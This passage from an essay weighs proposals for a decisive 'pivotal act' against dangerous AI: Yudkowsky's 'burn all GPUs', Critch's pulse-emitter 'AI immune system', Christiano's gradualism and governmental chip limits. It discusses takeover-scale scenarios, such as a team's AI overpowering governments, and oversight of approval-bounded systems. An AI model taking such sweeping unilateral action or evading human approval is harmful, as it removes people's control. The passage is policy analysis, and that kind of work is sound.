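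A year later Wentworth wrote that he should lose some credit for his prediction, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI research, though he still did not expect a ban. The comparison with viruses is also less one-sided than he made it sound, since the United States withheld new funding from some gain-of-function research between 2014 and 2017 and restricted funding again in 2025. But if one careless laboratory is enough to cause a disaster, as Yudkowsky believes about AI, partial restrictions will not prevent it.

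Yudkowsky replied more harshly to Critch's proposal that humanity, but not AI companies, should develop devices for destroying dangerous hardware in an emergency. He called it "obviously impossible in real life" and told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first. Critch then described an "AI immune system" in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, in which many states and companies would make the internet more secure and install pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI.

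Yudkowsky asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he said "burn all GPUs" to be "frank about these things being scary", and that a vague proposal only sounds milder. This is a fair criticism of the immune system. One reader thought that non-nuclear pulse weapons still used explosives. If so, a false alarm might mean firing a missile into another country. But Yudkowsky has been just as vague about the act he considers easier than burning GPUs, so nobody can compare it with Critch's proposal.

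Another commenter argued that a precaution can make a project safer without making the world safer. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators prevented harm from faulty tests by holding up testing, and the disease did more harm as a result. The commenter feared that extra hurdles would similarly make a careful AI project less likely to destroy the world but more likely to finish after a careless one. Requiring approval for each step has the same drawback, unless something also slows the careless project.

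### Who would let them do it

Critics also argue that a team would not stay in control for long after destroying the world's GPUs. A commenter on Critch's essay expected every government to treat the team as an enemy, destroy it unless it could defend itself, and rebuild the factories. The team's AI would have to be able to defeat every army on Earth to prevent this, and the team would probably have to govern afterwards.

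Another critic suggested that the nearest authority would arrest the team and take the AI. Yudkowsky answered that machines able to find and melt GPUs could probably melt other things too, or at least credibly threaten to. He may be right, but deterring governments as well as destroying GPUs is a much larger task, so burning GPUs would no longer be a "mild overestimate" of what is needed. An overseer who might have approved a narrow attack on computer chips would then have to approve preparations for war.

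A government that carried out the act itself might not need nanomachines. It would have less need for secrecy and could use police and courts at home, though it would still have to deal with other governments.

### Progress before the decisive moment

Christiano doubts that there will be a single decisive act. In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, he expected that before any AI could overpower people with nanotechnology, less capable systems would have either transformed human research or killed people in more mundane ways. He thought well-behaved AI systems could gradually reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, showing people convincingly what a dangerous AI could do, and taking up the opportunities that such an AI would otherwise use to grow.

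If he is right, the overseer's knowledge will improve, whereas Yudkowsky's comparison with an air conditioner in the thirteenth century assumes that nobody learns any physics before the design arrives. Approval-bounded systems might spend years helping chemists with smaller problems first, so the chemists who eventually judged a strange linkage would know more than today's chemists, and fewer of its features would look like mistakes to them. Recent protein-design programs fit this expectation, since they have improved laboratory work long before any AI could design a nanosystem.

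Ordinary progress would help careless developers too. In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Yudkowsky predicts that five other developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer can. Better research tools might shorten that interval. Christiano's argument therefore requires defences to improve at least as fast as the means of attack, and the success of protein design does not show that they will.

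Part of this disagreement is about whether sudden events decide the course of history. One commenter on Critch's second essay estimated a chance of about 2 to 5 per cent that a deliberate pivotal act would be the solution, and complained that the idea leads people to ignore many small changes that might add up. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* argues that such doubts are too general, because a rule that one dramatic act never decides a complex situation gives no warning of exceptions. That is a good reason to keep looking for such an act, but it does not make any particular act more likely to work.

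### Limits on chips

Governments could try to restrict AI chips without any new technology. Another commenter on Critch's first essay described the goal as a legitimate authority able to shut off the world's computing power. Officials could register chips when they leave the factory, inspect large data centres and require a licence for large training runs. This approach has a better starting point than one that relies on a swarm of nanomachines, since one company makes nearly all the leading chips and five American companies own most of the computing power. Smuggling would remain a problem, but lawmakers and inspectors could understand every step.

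In a 2023 essay for *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and track every GPU sold. His argument against weak acts does not rule this out. Governments' failure to do so already is a reason to expect the politics to be hard, but it does not show that the solution requires a design nobody can understand.

His other objection is that restraint only delays the danger, because algorithms keep improving. Suppose a dangerous AI would take 100,000 chips to train today, and better algorithms cut that number by two-thirds each year. After five years it would take about 400 chips. If inspectors could reliably find any group of 100 or more, restraint would work for a little over six years. Restrictions on publishing new algorithms might extend that period, and a lapse in enforcement would shorten it.

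Six years is much longer than the two years at most that Yudkowsky gives the first developers. *AGI Ruin* claims only that alignment is too hard to get right in the time available on the first critical attempt, and allows that people could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. Six years would allow twelve successive six-month trials of a treatment to raise intelligence, while two years would allow four, but a child with an edited genome would still not be old enough to join the research.
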